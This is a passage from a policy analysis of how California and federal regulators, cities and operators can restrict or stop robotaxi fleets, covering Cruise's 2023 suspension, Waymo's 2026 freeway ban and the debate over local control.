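| What the operator must show to have a restriction lifted | Data on how it has dealt with the problem | The same |

A company that carries paying passengers gets twice as much warning as one that is testing, presumably because a sudden stop does more damage to its business and its riders. The DMV must act on an imminent hazard from test cars but may choose whether to act on one from a commercial fleet, which is odd because commercial fleets are usually larger.

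If the DMV issues an immediate order against a commercial fleet, it must hold a hearing within 21 days of the operator's request, and the order stays in force in the meantime. The DMV's director or a staff member the director picks conducts the hearing, so the operator has to persuade the department that made the finding. The operator could still take the result to court.

The DMV must lift a restriction once the operator's data satisfy it, but the provisions on lifting set no deadline for that decision and no minimum amount of evidence. Waymo therefore has no set number of miles to drive before its freeway restriction can be lifted, whereas a robotaxi company that wants to add a new type of road to its permit must first drive 25,000 test miles across the places and conditions in which it plans to operate.

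### Half of Cruise's fleet

In August 2023, the DMV got Cruise to halve its fleet, to no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night, while the department investigated. The DMV couldn't yet order such a cut, so it needed Cruise's consent, which the company had good reason to give because it might otherwise have lost its permit.

The 2026 rules let the DMV itself order such a fleet cut, limit where and when the cars drive, or require a person in the car. Halving a fleet roughly halves the chances for a fault to appear, but each remaining car is as likely to fail as before. Just over six weeks after Cruise agreed to the cut, one of its remaining cars dragged a woman along Fifth Street. Removing a type of road from the permit keeps the cars out of the situation that triggers the fault, if the DMV has identified that situation correctly.

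### What Cruise showed the DMV

On October 3, 2023, the day after the crash, Cruise met with the DMV and the California Highway Patrol and showed them video from the car. According to the DMV's order of suspension, the footage ended when the car first stopped, and nobody from Cruise mentioned that the car had moved again. The DMV learned of the second movement from another government agency. It asked for the rest of the video and received it on October 13.

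Cruise at first maintained that it had shown the whole video. Its law firm, Quinn Emanuel, found that employees had meant to play the video without explaining it, and that poor internet connections had probably hampered officials' view of it at some of that day's meetings. More than 100 employees already knew about the dragging, and even if the video froze, anyone from the company could have told officials that the car had dragged the woman 20 feet. The firm blamed bad leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and did not find that Cruise had intended to deceive them.

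On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for commercial service and driverless testing, with immediate effect. Some accounts wrongly say that it revoked them. Cruise kept its permit to test with a driver and could apply to get the other two back. The DMV found that the cars weren't safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Under the rules then in force, the DMV could act immediately when the safety of people on the road required it.

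The DMV can still suspend a deployment permit immediately for misrepresentation. The 2026 rules also let it act, with 30 days' notice, over "incorrect or misleading information" in any submission. That wording more clearly covers an omission, such as a genuine video with the end missing, which a company might argue misrepresents nothing.

The fines came much later:

| Date | Who imposed it | Reason | Amount |
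|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | CPUC | Cruise delayed giving full information about the crash | $112,500 |
| September 2024 | NHTSA | Cruise left the dragging out of its crash reports | $1.5 million |
| November 2024 | Federal prosecutors | Cruise submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation | $500,000 |

NHTSA also required a plan for better reporting, and the prosecutors agreed to defer the criminal case for three years if Cruise met certain conditions. The three sums total just over $2.1 million, a small amount for a company on which General Motors had spent billions. Losing the permits hurt Cruise far more, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business.

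### What the DMV can find out without the operator

The DMV suspended Cruise 11 days after receiving the full video, which it knew to ask for only because another agency had told it about the dragging. The operator holds most of the evidence about a driverless car's mistake, because there is no driver to interview and the car's cameras and software logs belong to the company.

The California DMV requires each commercial car to have a recorder that saves sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision. The operator must keep the data for three years in a form that nobody can alter. This would preserve good evidence of how Cruise's car approached the woman, but the car began dragging her almost two seconds after the impact. A recorder that met only the minimum could miss the dragging, which Cruise failed to mention. The DMV may ask for more data, provided the operator has kept it.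 It could cheaply improve the rule by also requiring a minute of data after every collision.

The recorder also doesn't help when a car does something dangerous without hitting anything. Commercial robotaxi operators must send the DMV reports of collisions, immobilizations and miles driven, copies of their federal defect reports, and the police notices they receive. If a car drives through a closed work zone without getting stuck, the incident may not appear in any of these until the operator decides that the car has a defect. So the DMV may first hear about it from road workers, the Highway Patrol or social media.

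Once the department learns of an incident, it can send the company a preliminary information notice asking it to identify every similar incident, with videos, locations and software versions. The department can shorten the deadline if it suspects an imminent hazard. A credible report from the public is enough to justify a notice, even if it appeared only online. If the company fails to respond, the department may restrict or suspend its permit on that ground. The department still has to trust the company's search of its own records, so it helps if a second agency or a bystander has some of the same evidence.

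### The freeway order of November 11

The order against Waymo covers both its deployment permit and its driverless testing permit. In its public statement, the DMV cited two incidents. On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The next day, another Waymo tried to get past Highway Patrol cars on Interstate 280 in San Francisco during a traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back the vehicles behind them to clear the road ahead. Rivers reported that the robotaxi briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked its way. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes a widely circulated video in which an officer swerves in front of the car to slow it down.

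Waymo's recall report also lists three closed-lane incidents on November 9, two days before the order. The published accounts don't match these incidents to the three cars on Route 101, so it isn't clear how they are related.

The DMV's finding concerns only construction zones. The department called Waymo's driverless freeway driving an imminent hazard because of "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones" where people and equipment were present. Jonathan Groveman, a DMV spokesperson, said in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* that the traffic break had also contributed to the order. He said the new incidents came after restrictions and corrective actions that had followed similar incidents on May 18.

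That history is probably the best support for the finding. In May the DMV could expect new software to solve the problem. By November Waymo had updated every affected car and its cars were still driving into closed lanes, so the department had little reason to trust another quick repair. The lack of injuries is weak evidence against the finding, because the test concerns what may happen before an investigation ends. But if the hazard was imminent on November 11, it was probably already imminent in October, before most of the entries into closed lanes. The public record doesn't show when the DMV learned of each one.

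*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that, to get the order lifted, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and "other roadway situations" within their design domain. The first two items match the two incidents. The third could cover almost anything on a freeway, so the department has a lot of discretion over when to stop asking for evidence.

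The DMV didn't announce the order until November 17, when it emailed reporters, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). If Waymo received the order on November 11, its five days to request a quick hearing had run out by then. In its public statement, Waymo said it was working with the DMV to resume freeway driving and didn't mention a hearing.

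Waymo called the Route 101 incidents "construction zone encounters", stressed that nobody had been hurt and, according to Potter, described them as "largely isolated incidents". That description is hard to reconcile with eleven incidents in 40 days, after 13 entries in April and May. Claims Journal's *Waymo Halts Freeway Rides After Crackdown by California DMV* (2026) reported that the company nevertheless did more than the order required by pausing freeway driving in its other markets too. It kept testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, which may help it collect the evidence the DMV wants.

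At the end of November, Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy for its freeway recall, and the DMV had given no date for a decision.

The recall also gives the DMV a power it hasn't publicly used, which is to immediately suspend cars that are subject to an open NHTSA recall of their driving system. The freeway recall appears to cover Waymo's whole fleet, so in principle the DMV could have suspended every Waymo car in California once the company filed its report on November 19. Doing so would have made little sense, because the fault concerns freeways and the cars were no longer driving on them without a human. It would also have given operators a reason to delay a recall until they had finished the repair. The DMV would do better to reserve this power for faults that the operator can't avoid by keeping its cars away from particular roads or conditions.

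### Eighty-two percent fewer injuries

Waymo claims that its cars have 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers. The comparison covers more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, according to Fortune. If the claim is roughly right, the record is impressive and a good reason not to ban the company's cars altogether. But a fleet with that record can still have a serious and urgent fault.

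Suppose Waymo's cars had 18 injury crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had 100. One more crash, in which a robotaxi enters a closed lane and hits a road worker, would lower the reduction from 82% to 81%. That change would be easy to miss in a chart, even though road workers bear all the added risk.

The average also ends in June, before the autumn incidents. Including them wouldn't have changed it, because it counts injuries, and a car that narrowly misses a work crew injures no one. The 11 incidents without a collision also don't prove that such incidents are harmless. If each had a one-in-ten chance of ending in a collision, there would still be about a 31% chance that none of the 11 did.

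Waymo could fairly argue that the order increases risk elsewhere. Some passengers who need a fast trip to the airport will now go with a human driver, who may be more likely to crash. Others will stay with Waymo and spend longer on city streets, among pedestrians and cyclists. Whether this outweighs the danger to road crews depends on how safe the cars are on freeways, which an average across all of Waymo's driverless miles doesn't measure.

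The argument is stronger under the unreasonable-risk test, which allows the department to compare robotaxis with the alternatives. For an imminent hazard, the department must decide whether a severe injury is substantially likely to occur before it finishes investigating. It can still consider the average when choosing how to respond. The choice in November was proportionate because Waymo's cars kept driving on surface streets, where they were giving more than half a million rides a week.

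### Police notices without a fine

Most robotaxi traffic violations will never justify restricting the whole fleet. Since July 1, 2026, California police have been able to record them in a notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance. The officer writes down the alleged violation, the date, time and place, and the car's license plate number, and confirms that the automated driving system was engaged.

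After a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice with the car's registration papers or hands it to a company representative, and the operator must forward it to the DMV. If the officer saw the violation but didn't stop the car, the officer must send copies to the DMV and the operator within 72 hours. The DMV can then request sensor data, along with audio and video of any stop.

Critics usually object that a human driver would be fined for running a red light, but a company whose car does so only receives a notice. A traffic violation isn't on the California DMV's list of grounds for restricting a permit, so the department would have to use the notices as evidence of an unreasonable risk or an imminent hazard.

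Ordinary fines probably wouldn't change operators' behavior much. A red-light ticket costs a California driver about $500. If Waymo received 100 a week, it would pay $50,000, or about ten cents for each of its half a million weekly rides. Individual drivers have more to fear from losing their licence, which can happen in California if they collect four violation points in a year. Operators face no equivalent threshold. The DMV could set one, such as a number of serious violations per million miles that automatically triggers a review. Companies would then know what to expect, and the department would find it harder to ignore many notices.

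The industry seems comfortable with the new system. In California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*, Jeff Farrah, head of the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, welcomed the regulations as "a clear, workable path to test and deploy". Even an operator whose cars violate an emergency geofence would get 30 days' notice of a restriction or suspension, unless the violation amounts to an imminent hazard or there is another ground for immediate action.

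### What the federal agency can do

NHTSA does not issue a permit that it could suspend, because carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards and the agency checks afterwards. When it suspects a defect, it can open an investigation, demand documents and eventually order a recall, which the company may contest in court. Most companies file a recall before the agency orders one. NHTSA can also fine a company that hides information, as it did with Cruise.

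These powers apply in every state, but they work slowly. In its 2016 policy on automated vehicles, the federal government suggested creating a power to order an immediate halt when a car poses an imminent hazard. NHTSA had no such general power, and it has dealt with Waymo through investigations, recalls and deadlines. In November 2026 it was still checking Waymo's year-old remedy for the school bus fault, Claims Journal reported.

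NHTSA can move faster when a vehicle needs its special permission to be on the road. In February 2020, after a passenger fell inside a driverless shuttle in Columbus, Ohio, the agency stopped the French company EasyMile from carrying passengers in ten states. It could do so because EasyMile had imported the shuttles under a federal exemption. Robotaxis without a steering wheel or pedals often need an exemption too, so NHTSA may have more control over them than over Waymo's current cars.

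California relies on NHTSA for some of its reporting rules. Operators send the California DMV the same crash reports they send NHTSA, and they must copy the DMV on defect reports the same day. If NHTSA withdraws the federal reporting order, operators in California must keep reporting under the June 2025 version.

### Where federal law may override the state's

Under the main federal vehicle safety law, once NHTSA has set a standard for some aspect of a car's performance, a state may not enforce a different one. This is called preemption, and it is why California can't write its own rules for brakes. Traditionally, states have decided who may drive, where and how fast, while NHTSA has regulated the car. That division is hard to apply to a robotaxi, because the system that drives it is part of the car.

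NHTSA has not set a general standard for how well an automated system must drive, so California's requirements have little to contradict directly. A company could still argue that they obstruct a federal policy. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court blocked a lawsuit over a car without an airbag because the government had deliberately let carmakers choose among several safety devices. In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), it allowed a lawsuit over a lap belt. Federal rules had also given the carmaker a choice in that case, but preserving the choice wasn't an important federal aim. A robotaxi company would have to show that leaving automated driving largely unregulated is a deliberate federal policy like the one in *Geier*.

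The ban on freeway driving would probably survive such a challenge, since it limits where cars may go, much as a state bars learner drivers from certain roads. The condition for lifting the ban is more vulnerable, because requiring proof that a car can detect construction zones and emergency vehicles looks a lot like setting a performance standard. California could respond that it also requires human drivers to pass a test.

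Companies prefer a single federal rule because they don't want to redesign their service for each state. That argument is reasonable for sensors and software, but weaker for emergency geofences and police notices, which depend on local agencies and mostly require the company to answer messages.

In 2017 the House of Representatives passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have stopped states from regulating the design, construction or performance of automated vehicles but left them in charge of licensing, registration and traffic law. The Senate never passed its own version. A new bill with the same name cleared a House subcommittee in February 2026.

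If Congress adopted the 2017 wording, the disputes would be about what "performance" means. California could call its freeway order a licensing decision, and Waymo could say that the DMV was judging how well the car performed. Both would be right, so a judge might have to decide whether the DMV could keep the cars off the freeway. Congress could avoid this by explicitly allowing states to restrict a fleet they have found to be an imminent hazard, at least until NHTSA has investigated.

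## Whether cities should have a say

California does not let its cities regulate robotaxis, though the state may one day have to defend its own rules against Congress. At a March 2026 hearing on San Francisco's power cut, Supervisor Bilal Mahmood complained that "the city cannot regulate Waymo or any other autonomous vehicle company", according to The Voice of San Francisco.

Mahmood was right about the law. The state constitution bars cities from regulating matters that the legislature has given to the CPUC, which include paid rides in driverless cars. The legislature has left the cars' safety on the road to the DMV. Cities and counties do license taxis, but the law treats a robotaxi as a "charter-party carrier", like a limousine, rather than as a taxi. San Francisco can therefore limit the number of taxis but not the number of Waymos. The San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance wants the CPUC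 to ban the word "robotaxi", partly because it suggests that the cars follow taxi rules.

A city can still close a street or ban parking at a kerb, but generally only if the rule applies to everyone.

### Four kinds of local power

People who call for "local control" may want any of four things:

| Power | What a city could do with it | What California's cities have now |
|---|---|---|
| Veto | Refuse the service or end it | Nothing on city streets; an airport can refuse on its own property |
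| Conditions | Cap the fleet, limit its hours or keep it off certain streets | Only what operators agree to, as for San Francisco's Fleet Week |
| Right to data | Require the number, place and length of stops | Only what the operators or the state choose to release |
| Emergency orders | Clear an area for a stated time | Emergency geofences, since July 2026 |

A city that can veto robotaxi service can usually get conditions as well, because the company would rather bargain than stay out. San Francisco owns its international airport, and a robotaxi company needs the airport's consent to carry passengers there. The airport admitted Waymo in stages, approving passenger trips from January 29, 2026, as the last phase of a pilot that began in September 2025 (Pack, 2026, *Autonomous taxi service approved to begin passenger operations at San Francisco Airport*).

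The taxi workers doubt that airports will use this power well. They asked the CPUC to keep robotaxis at a distance from the terminals, because an airport competing with nearby airports for travellers may not want to impose strict terms itself. Cities that compete for jobs and investment could face the same pressure.

### San Francisco's objections in 2023

On May 31, 2023, San Francisco's transport officials wrote to the CPUC to say that driverless technology wasn't ready for unrestricted commercial service. The president of the police officers' union sent a similar warning in June. An Associated Press report by Liedtke attributed two postponed votes to growing resistance.

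The city mostly wanted more time. One official, cited by the Los Angeles Times (2023), didn't oppose robotaxis but wanted the companies to first explain why their software mishandled emergency scenes and how they would fix it.

On August 10, after more than seven hours of public comment, the commission voted 3–1 to let Cruise and Waymo charge fares at all hours. Commissioner John Reynolds, a former Cruise lawyer who had rejected calls to recuse himself, admitted that the data didn't yet allow a comparison with human drivers. He voted for the expansion anyway, citing the technology's potential to make roads safer, according to SFist's *State Commission Votes to Approve Autonomous Taxi Expansion in San Francisco* (2023).

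Los Angeles and Santa Monica had also complained that cities had too little control. The commission replied that cities could issue traffic tickets, Lookout reported. That was a poor answer because the cars had no driver to ticket.

Although it drew seven hours of comment, the vote concerned only fares, not whether the cars could drive. Waymo was already giving free rides in San Francisco with about 100 cars. A refusal would have cost the companies money and probably slowed their growth, but their cars could still have driven in the city and gotten stuck there.

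San Francisco asked for a rehearing, and in November 2023 the commission modified its Waymo resolution but left the approval in force. The city went to court in December. The approval "has withstood legal challenge", according to *Track 1A Decision* (Baker, 2026), a commissioner's draft ruling.

The dispute over Cruise ended sooner. The DMV suspended the company's driverless permits 75 days after the vote, so Cruise automatically lost its CPUC authority too. San Francisco had been right that Cruise needed more time. But postponing the vote again might not have prevented the October crash, because Cruise had been running driverless cars in the city at night long before the August vote.

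### San Diego's protest

San Diego's Metropolitan Transit System runs the region's buses and trolleys and regulates its taxis. In November 2025, two weeks after Waymo announced that it was coming to the city, the agency's taxi committee voted to oppose the plan, Times of San Diego (2025) reported. The full board voted the same way, 12 to 1, on January 15, 2026. According to Times of San Diego (2026), the board also urged the state to restore "the right of communities to vote on whether autonomous vehicles may operate".

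San Diego's officials didn't all agree. Mayor Todd Gloria had welcomed Waymo as a way to make transport more accessible, according to a blog post, *Waymo Comes to San Diego* (2026). A statement on the city's website, *MTS Board Passes Resolution to Push Back on Driverless Vehicle Expansion* (2026), praised the board for defending jobs, safety and democracy.

MTS made three points in its protest to the CPUC:

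- Waymo's cars could stall and block streets or trolley tracks, as they had blocked streets in San Francisco's power cut.
- Waymo would take business from taxis.
- Cities and counties should have a say in whether robotaxis come to their communities.

CPUC staff approved Waymo's expansion on August 14, 2026. They found in the *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) that none of these points was a proper ground for protest.

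To see why, it helps to know what the staff were deciding. When a company first applies to offer paid driverless rides, the commissioners vote. When it later wants to serve a new area, it needs the DMV's approval and then sends the CPUC an updated passenger safety plan, which covers such matters as how riders find the right car and how they reach a human in an emergency. The staff only check that the plan meets the existing requirements. Waymo has been through the process four times:

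| Waymo applied | Area | Who approved it | Days taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 12, 2022 | San Francisco and part of San Mateo County | The commissioners | 241 |
| January 19, 2024 | Parts of Los Angeles and more of the Peninsula south of San Francisco | The staff | 42 |
| March 26, 2025 | More of the Peninsula, and San José | The staff | 54 |
| January 28, 2026 | More of Northern and Southern California, including San Diego | The staff | 198 |

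Los Angeles and San Mateo County officials opposed Waymo's 2024 expansion and wanted local governments to have more say, according to Fortune's *Waymo approved to expand robotaxi service in California* (2024). Several opponents asked the commissioners to review the staff's approval, but the commissioners upheld it that June.

A protest against an updated plan can argue that the company failed to give proper notice, that the request is unjust or breaks the law or a CPUC order, or that the filing contains serious errors or omissions. It can also argue that the matter needs a hearing or is already before the commission in a formal case. But it can't reopen a policy the commission has already settled, such as whether cities get a veto. The CPUC declined to give them one in 2020, when it set the terms for paid driverless service. San Francisco's transport agencies contested that decision in SFMTA's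 *Application for Rehearing of Decision 20-11-046*. The commission modified the decision in 2021 without adding a veto.

The staff therefore treated the taxi trade and local control as policy questions for a separate rulemaking. They referred the complaint about blocked tracks to the DMV because it concerned how safely the cars drive. But the DMV had approved the San Diego area on November 21, 2025, eight weeks before the MTS board voted and a month before the power cut that MTS cited, which was its best evidence.

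MTS might have done better with a narrower complaint. Waymo pointed out that nobody had challenged the adequacy of its plan. MTS could have argued that the plan didn't explain how to get passengers out of a car stalled on trolley tracks. If that was true, the omission would have been a valid ground. The staff showed some interest in the subject in May, when they asked Waymo for more detail on protecting riders during major disruptions. Even so, winning this argument would have led to a better plan, not a refusal.

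Maxwell (2026) reported in *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area* that Waymo said it would expand gradually and focus on San Diego next. Murga (2026) reported in *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* that by November local transport officials were again calling for more control, this time after the freeway ban and an incident at a San Diego trolley station.

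### The rulemaking and the bills

The rulemaking to which the staff referred San Diego is R.25-08-013. The CPUC (2025) opened it on August 28, 2025, to settle the questions left over from its earlier robotaxi case. The commissioner in charge, Matthew Baker, published a draft of the first main decision on September 4, 2026. It gives cities some of the information they asked for and no new power over service on their streets:

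| What local bodies or unions asked for | What Baker's draft does |
|---|---|
| Public maps and limits of every company's operating area | Extends publication to two more types of permit |
| Advance notice when that area changes | Requires an update within one business day after the DMV approves the change |
| Another 30 days of test driving before some changes, such as adding freeways | Rejects this for companies already operating |
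| Local approval before a suspended company returns | Leaves the decision to CPUC staff, who may refer hard cases to the commissioners |
| Published proof that an airport has consented | Requires it |

Los Angeles had asked for the extra test driving, and the DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways within ten weeks of the draft. But thirty more days of testing probably wouldn't have exposed the fault, because Waymo had driven millions of freeway miles before it opened the service.

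On October 29, ride-hail drivers and local officials rallied outside the CPUC to demand more say for cities, according to KQED's *California Lawmakers and Drivers Pressure Regulators to Reign In Autonomous Vehicles*. Hale (2026), in *California Lets Robotaxi Services Serve Airports*, reported on December 8 that the commission had voted 5–0 to drop its approval step for airport rides while keeping the airports' right to refuse. If that is correct, the final rule goes further than Baker's draft, which still required staff to issue an approval notice. The rulemaking was due to cover children who ride alone next.

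The legislature could give cities a veto, but it has so far preferred narrower measures. Senate Bill 915 would have let cities set up their own robotaxi permit programmes in 2024, with limits on fleet size and hours. *Robotaxis Make Headway in California*, an R Street Institute column against local regulation, notes that the bill died. The legislature did pass AB 1777, the emergency geofence law, that year.

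Senate Bill 1246, from 2026, adds a local penalty. From 2028, an operator whose car obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes may have to pay up to $10,000, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026). Waymo said in 2023 that it took 10 minutes on average to respond to an unresponsive car. An operator that performs at that level would rarely have to pay, even if its cars often held up fire engines.

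### Nevada, Texas and New York

Other states divide the power differently, but usually keep most of it themselves. On August 20, 2026, the Nevada Transportation Authority (2026) approved Tesla, Waymo and Aviari Services for paid driverless rides in Clark County, which includes Las Vegas. It attached conditions and limited where the cars may drive. The approved area contains the city's main airport, but the companies need separate authorization to serve it. An airport in Nevada, like one in California, can therefore delay a service that the state has already approved.

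Texas cities have less say because a 2017 state law forbids them to regulate automated vehicles. Under the Texas DMV's rules, companies apply to that department for permission to operate. Local bodies can only make requests, and Waymo refused when Austin's school district asked it to keep its cars off the roads at school bus times.

New York City has had real control over testing. In August 2025 its transport department permitted Waymo to test up to eight cars in Manhattan and Downtown Brooklyn, with a trained specialist behind the wheel. State law already required a person in the driver's seat, and the city added its own conditions.

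These arrangements suggest that local consent can work in principle. New York issued a local permit for eight test cars, and airports regularly negotiate terms with robotaxi companies. But an airport is a single property with one owner, and a company can serve the rest of a city without it. A city's veto over public streets would affect many more people, including residents of neighboring cities.

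### The argument for a veto

The case for letting a city refuse robotaxis runs roughly as follows:

1. The city bears much of the disruption when robotaxis fail.
2. It knows its own streets better than the state does.
3. It answers to the people who live on those streets.
4. So it should decide whether the service may operate there.

San Francisco has good evidence of disruption. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs its emergency department, told the March hearing that city crews had become "a default roadside assistance for these vehicles". The city can't easily quantify the harm, but SFMTA argued to the CPUC that preparing for the next emergency mattered more than quantifying it.

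The disruption robotaxis cause gives cities good reason to demand payment, information and the means to limit the damage, but weaker reason to refuse the service. Delivery vans also block streets, and cities ticket them without banning deliveries. Disruption would justify a veto only if it outweighed the benefits of the service and no milder power could control it. California's cities can't yet show that milder powers fail, because the emergency geofence is only five months old and cities still have no right to the stoppage data.

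Local knowledge is more useful for setting conditions on robotaxi service than for judging whether the driving software is safe. A transit agency knows which trolley crossing backs up at rush hour, and a fire chief knows which driveway has to stay clear. The DMV is unlikely to know either. Judging the software takes engineers, and few of California's nearly 500 cities could afford to hire them. If each city examined Waymo's safety case separately, most would end up relying on the DMV or on the company.

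Of the three premises, only the democratic one directly supports a veto, because it concerns who should decide rather than how well they would decide. The Transport Workers Union's *Decision to Expand Robotaxi Operations in San Francisco* objected in 2023 that the governor had appointed every member of the CPUC. Californians elect the governor, so they have some democratic control over the commission. But few people choose a governor for their views on robotaxis, while a mayor may well lose votes at the next election if stalled robotaxis fill the city's streets.

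It is less clear who speaks for the residents. In San Diego, the mayor welcomed Waymo and the transit board opposed it. The board wanted communities to vote on the question. A vote would show what the majority wants, but a majority made up of people who can drive might give little weight to those who can't.

### The replies

Waymo's main reply is that local vetoes would create a patchwork. If a route crosses ten cities and each independently has a 90% chance of consenting, the chance that all ten consent is only about 35%. One small city in the middle could force every car to detour, or end the route, even though most of the passengers live elsewhere.

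The objection that local rules would create a patchwork is much weaker against city powers other than a veto. All cities could receive the same data in the same format, and California's emergency geofences already follow one procedure statewide. Conditions could be as hard to follow as a set of vetoes if every city wrote its own, but the state could let cities choose from a short list of options, such as keeping cars off a particular trolley crossing.

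Opponents of local control also suspect that cities will protect existing businesses. The San Diego campaign began in a taxi committee whose parent agency regulates taxis, which gives them some grounds for suspicion. The warning about trolley tracks may still be right, but an agency with a veto could cite the tracks when its aim was to protect taxis. Companies can also win local allies. Mission Local (2023) reported that two union locals signed labour agreements with Cruise before the 2023 vote, while many others opposed the expansion. A right to data is harder to abuse than a veto, because knowing where the cars stop doesn't let anyone keep them out.

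Job losses are also a legitimate concern. The taxi workers have proposed a fund to soften the economic effects, and the service workers' union, SEIU, wants the CPUC to consider limits on fleet size and help for displaced drivers. A city veto would protect drivers only where the council was willing to use it, and a driver who works across several cities would still face competition in those that allowed robotaxis.

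Refusing robotaxis could also lead to deaths and injuries. Suppose human drivers would have 100 injury crashes over the distance that robotaxis would drive in a city. If Waymo's claimed 82% reduction holds there and every robotaxi mile replaces a mile driven by a human, a veto would lead to 82 more injury crashes. If only half of the miles replace human driving and the rest are extra trips, it would lead to 32 more. Either increase would be serious, but neither figure includes harm to patients in delayed ambulances. In August 2023, Commissioner Reynolds could cite only the technology's potential, so a city that asked for a delay then wasn't rejecting a proven benefit.

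Disability groups' support for robotaxis is harder to answer. When Waymo applied to expand in January 2026, the CPUC received 29 supportive responses, including letters from the National Federation of the Blind of California, LightHouse for the Blind and the Foundation Fighting Blindness. The number of letters proves little about public opinion, since many came from business groups and many described Waymo's work in the community. But blind people depend on others for most car trips, so they have a real interest in the service, and a city that vetoed it would be deciding for people with few alternatives.

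These replies are good reasons to deny cities a general veto over an established service, at least while cities lack the data to show that it does more harm than good. But they don't justify limiting cities to emergency orders. San Diego's transit agency had a specific concern about its tracks, and neither state agency had to answer it before Waymo's expansion went ahead. The DMV could be required to invite such warnings before it approves a new area and to publish its reasons if it rejects them. That would make use of the city's knowledge of its streets without letting the city block the service for people who want it.

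## How the power to stop should be divided and checked

Cities know their streets and operators know their software, but neither is an ideal holder of the power to stop. It helps to compare all the candidates on the same five criteria:

- Speed: how long the holder takes to notice a danger, decide, and get the cars stopped.
- Knowledge: what the holder knows about the fault, the street and the effects of stopping.
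- Incentives: whether the holder suffers both when the cars do harm and when they stop for no good reason.
- Legitimacy: whether the holder answers to the people affected, under rules they can look up.
- Liability to correction: whether someone else can discover a mistake, reverse it and hold somebody responsible.

| Holder | Speed | Knowledge | Incentives | Legitimacy | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
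| Operator | Fast, once it has decided | Strong on the software, weaker on the scene | Pays for lost rides, but for only part of the harm | Answers to owners and customers | Hard, because it holds the records |
| Police officer or firefighter | Fast, for the car in front of them | Strong on the scene, weak on the software | Faces blame for harm, rarely for lost rides | Acts under public law | Hard, if nobody logs the order |
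| City emergency centre | Minutes, through the operator | Knows the emergency, but not where every car is | Much like the officer's | Answers to elected city leaders | Hard, if nobody logs the order |
| State regulator | Usually days or weeks | Depends on what the operator reports | Faces blame for crashes, and some for lost service | Answers to the state government | Easier, through hearings and courts |

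Those who can order a stop fastest are the hardest to correct, because a hearing takes longer than most emergencies last. One option is to let them order only small or short stops, so that a mistaken stop does little damage before it ends.

### Operators, officials or both

The industry's proposals come closest to leaving the decision to stop robotaxis with operators under general law. In *Testimony of Jeff Farrah*, Farrah (2026) asked the Senate for a comprehensive federal framework on behalf of the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the framework would include stronger federal safety requirements, a national safety database that NHTSA would share with the states, and updated standards for conventional vehicles. The transport secretary, Sean Duffy, went further in July and asked Congress for a voluntary pilot programme that could override state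 law, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Axios' *Robotaxi growth meets a regulatory maze* (2026) noted that Congress had still passed no law on driverless cars by mid-July.

A national data store would help every regulator, since a fault in Phoenix may be an early warning for Los Angeles. But if federal law also displaced the states' powers, the daily decision to stop would rest almost entirely with the companies. *Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* (2023) warned Congress that the companies have significant incentives to cut corners on safety. *Written Testimony of Professor Bryant Walker Smith* pointed out that it is the states that can order unsafe vehicles off the road, and called the federal agencies tiny. Consumer Reports' *Letter to Senate Commerce Committee* opposed removing state and local safeguards.

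Other proposals would give people at the scene a way to control the car. Smith (2026), in *Answers to the Democratic Questions for the Record*, wants every car to have manual controls for first responders, with appropriate safeguards. A firefighter in bulky gloves may not be able to use a phone, and may not hear the remote agent over the noise. Printed instructions don't solve this, since NHTSA's database holds 636 emergency response guides for electric vehicles alone. According to Smith, a House bill would stop states from requiring backup physical controls. NACTO, the national association of city transport officials, suggests a cruder fallback in *Robotaxis Aren’t Coming, They’re Here* (2026), which is to use a large vehicle to push robotaxis that are hard to override out of the way.

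The usual objection is security. Futurism's *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention* (2026) reported that Lars Moravy, a Tesla vice president, told senators that nobody can reach the controls for going, stopping and steering from outside the car. That seems to conflict with Tesla's statement to Senator Markey that its staff can drive a car remotely at low speed. Security is a better argument against a remote stop button for officials than against a lever in the cabin, because a thief who steals a dispatcher's password might stop hundreds of cars, while one who learns to work the lever can stop only one.

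Transport unions want a worker in the vehicle as well as a stop control. TTD, an American labour federation, argues in its *Statement for the Record Senate Commerce Hearing on Self Driving Cars* (2026) that automated public transit will always need human operators on board. This makes sense for a bus, where 50 passengers share the cost of one wage, but in a robotaxi with a single passenger it would restore most of the cost of a taxi.

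A regulator could also watch the fleet itself. NACTO wants cities to require permit holders to share data, including the number of cars and details of incidents. It recommends an open standard, the Mobility Data Specification, through which companies can send the city each vehicle's status and location, and the city can send back stay-away zones. The California DMV instead collects operating data monthly or quarterly.

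With live data, a regulator could learn of a jam in time to act, but somebody would have to judge the alarms. Suppose each car sets off one false alarm per 1,000 hours of driving. With 1,200 cars driving around the clock, staff would get about 29 false alarms a day and would soon learn to ignore them. An alarm that sounds when ten cars stall in one district would be more useful. Live locations can also reveal where people go, even without their names, such as when only one car leaves a quiet street at 6 a.m. and drives to a clinic.

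Koopman and Missy Cummings want more of the checking done before an emergency. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, both said operators should need additional permits once their fleets pass a certain size. Koopman wanted proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake, and Cummings wanted federal rules that guarantee backup remote staff. These proposals would reduce emergency stops, but someone would still need the power to order one.

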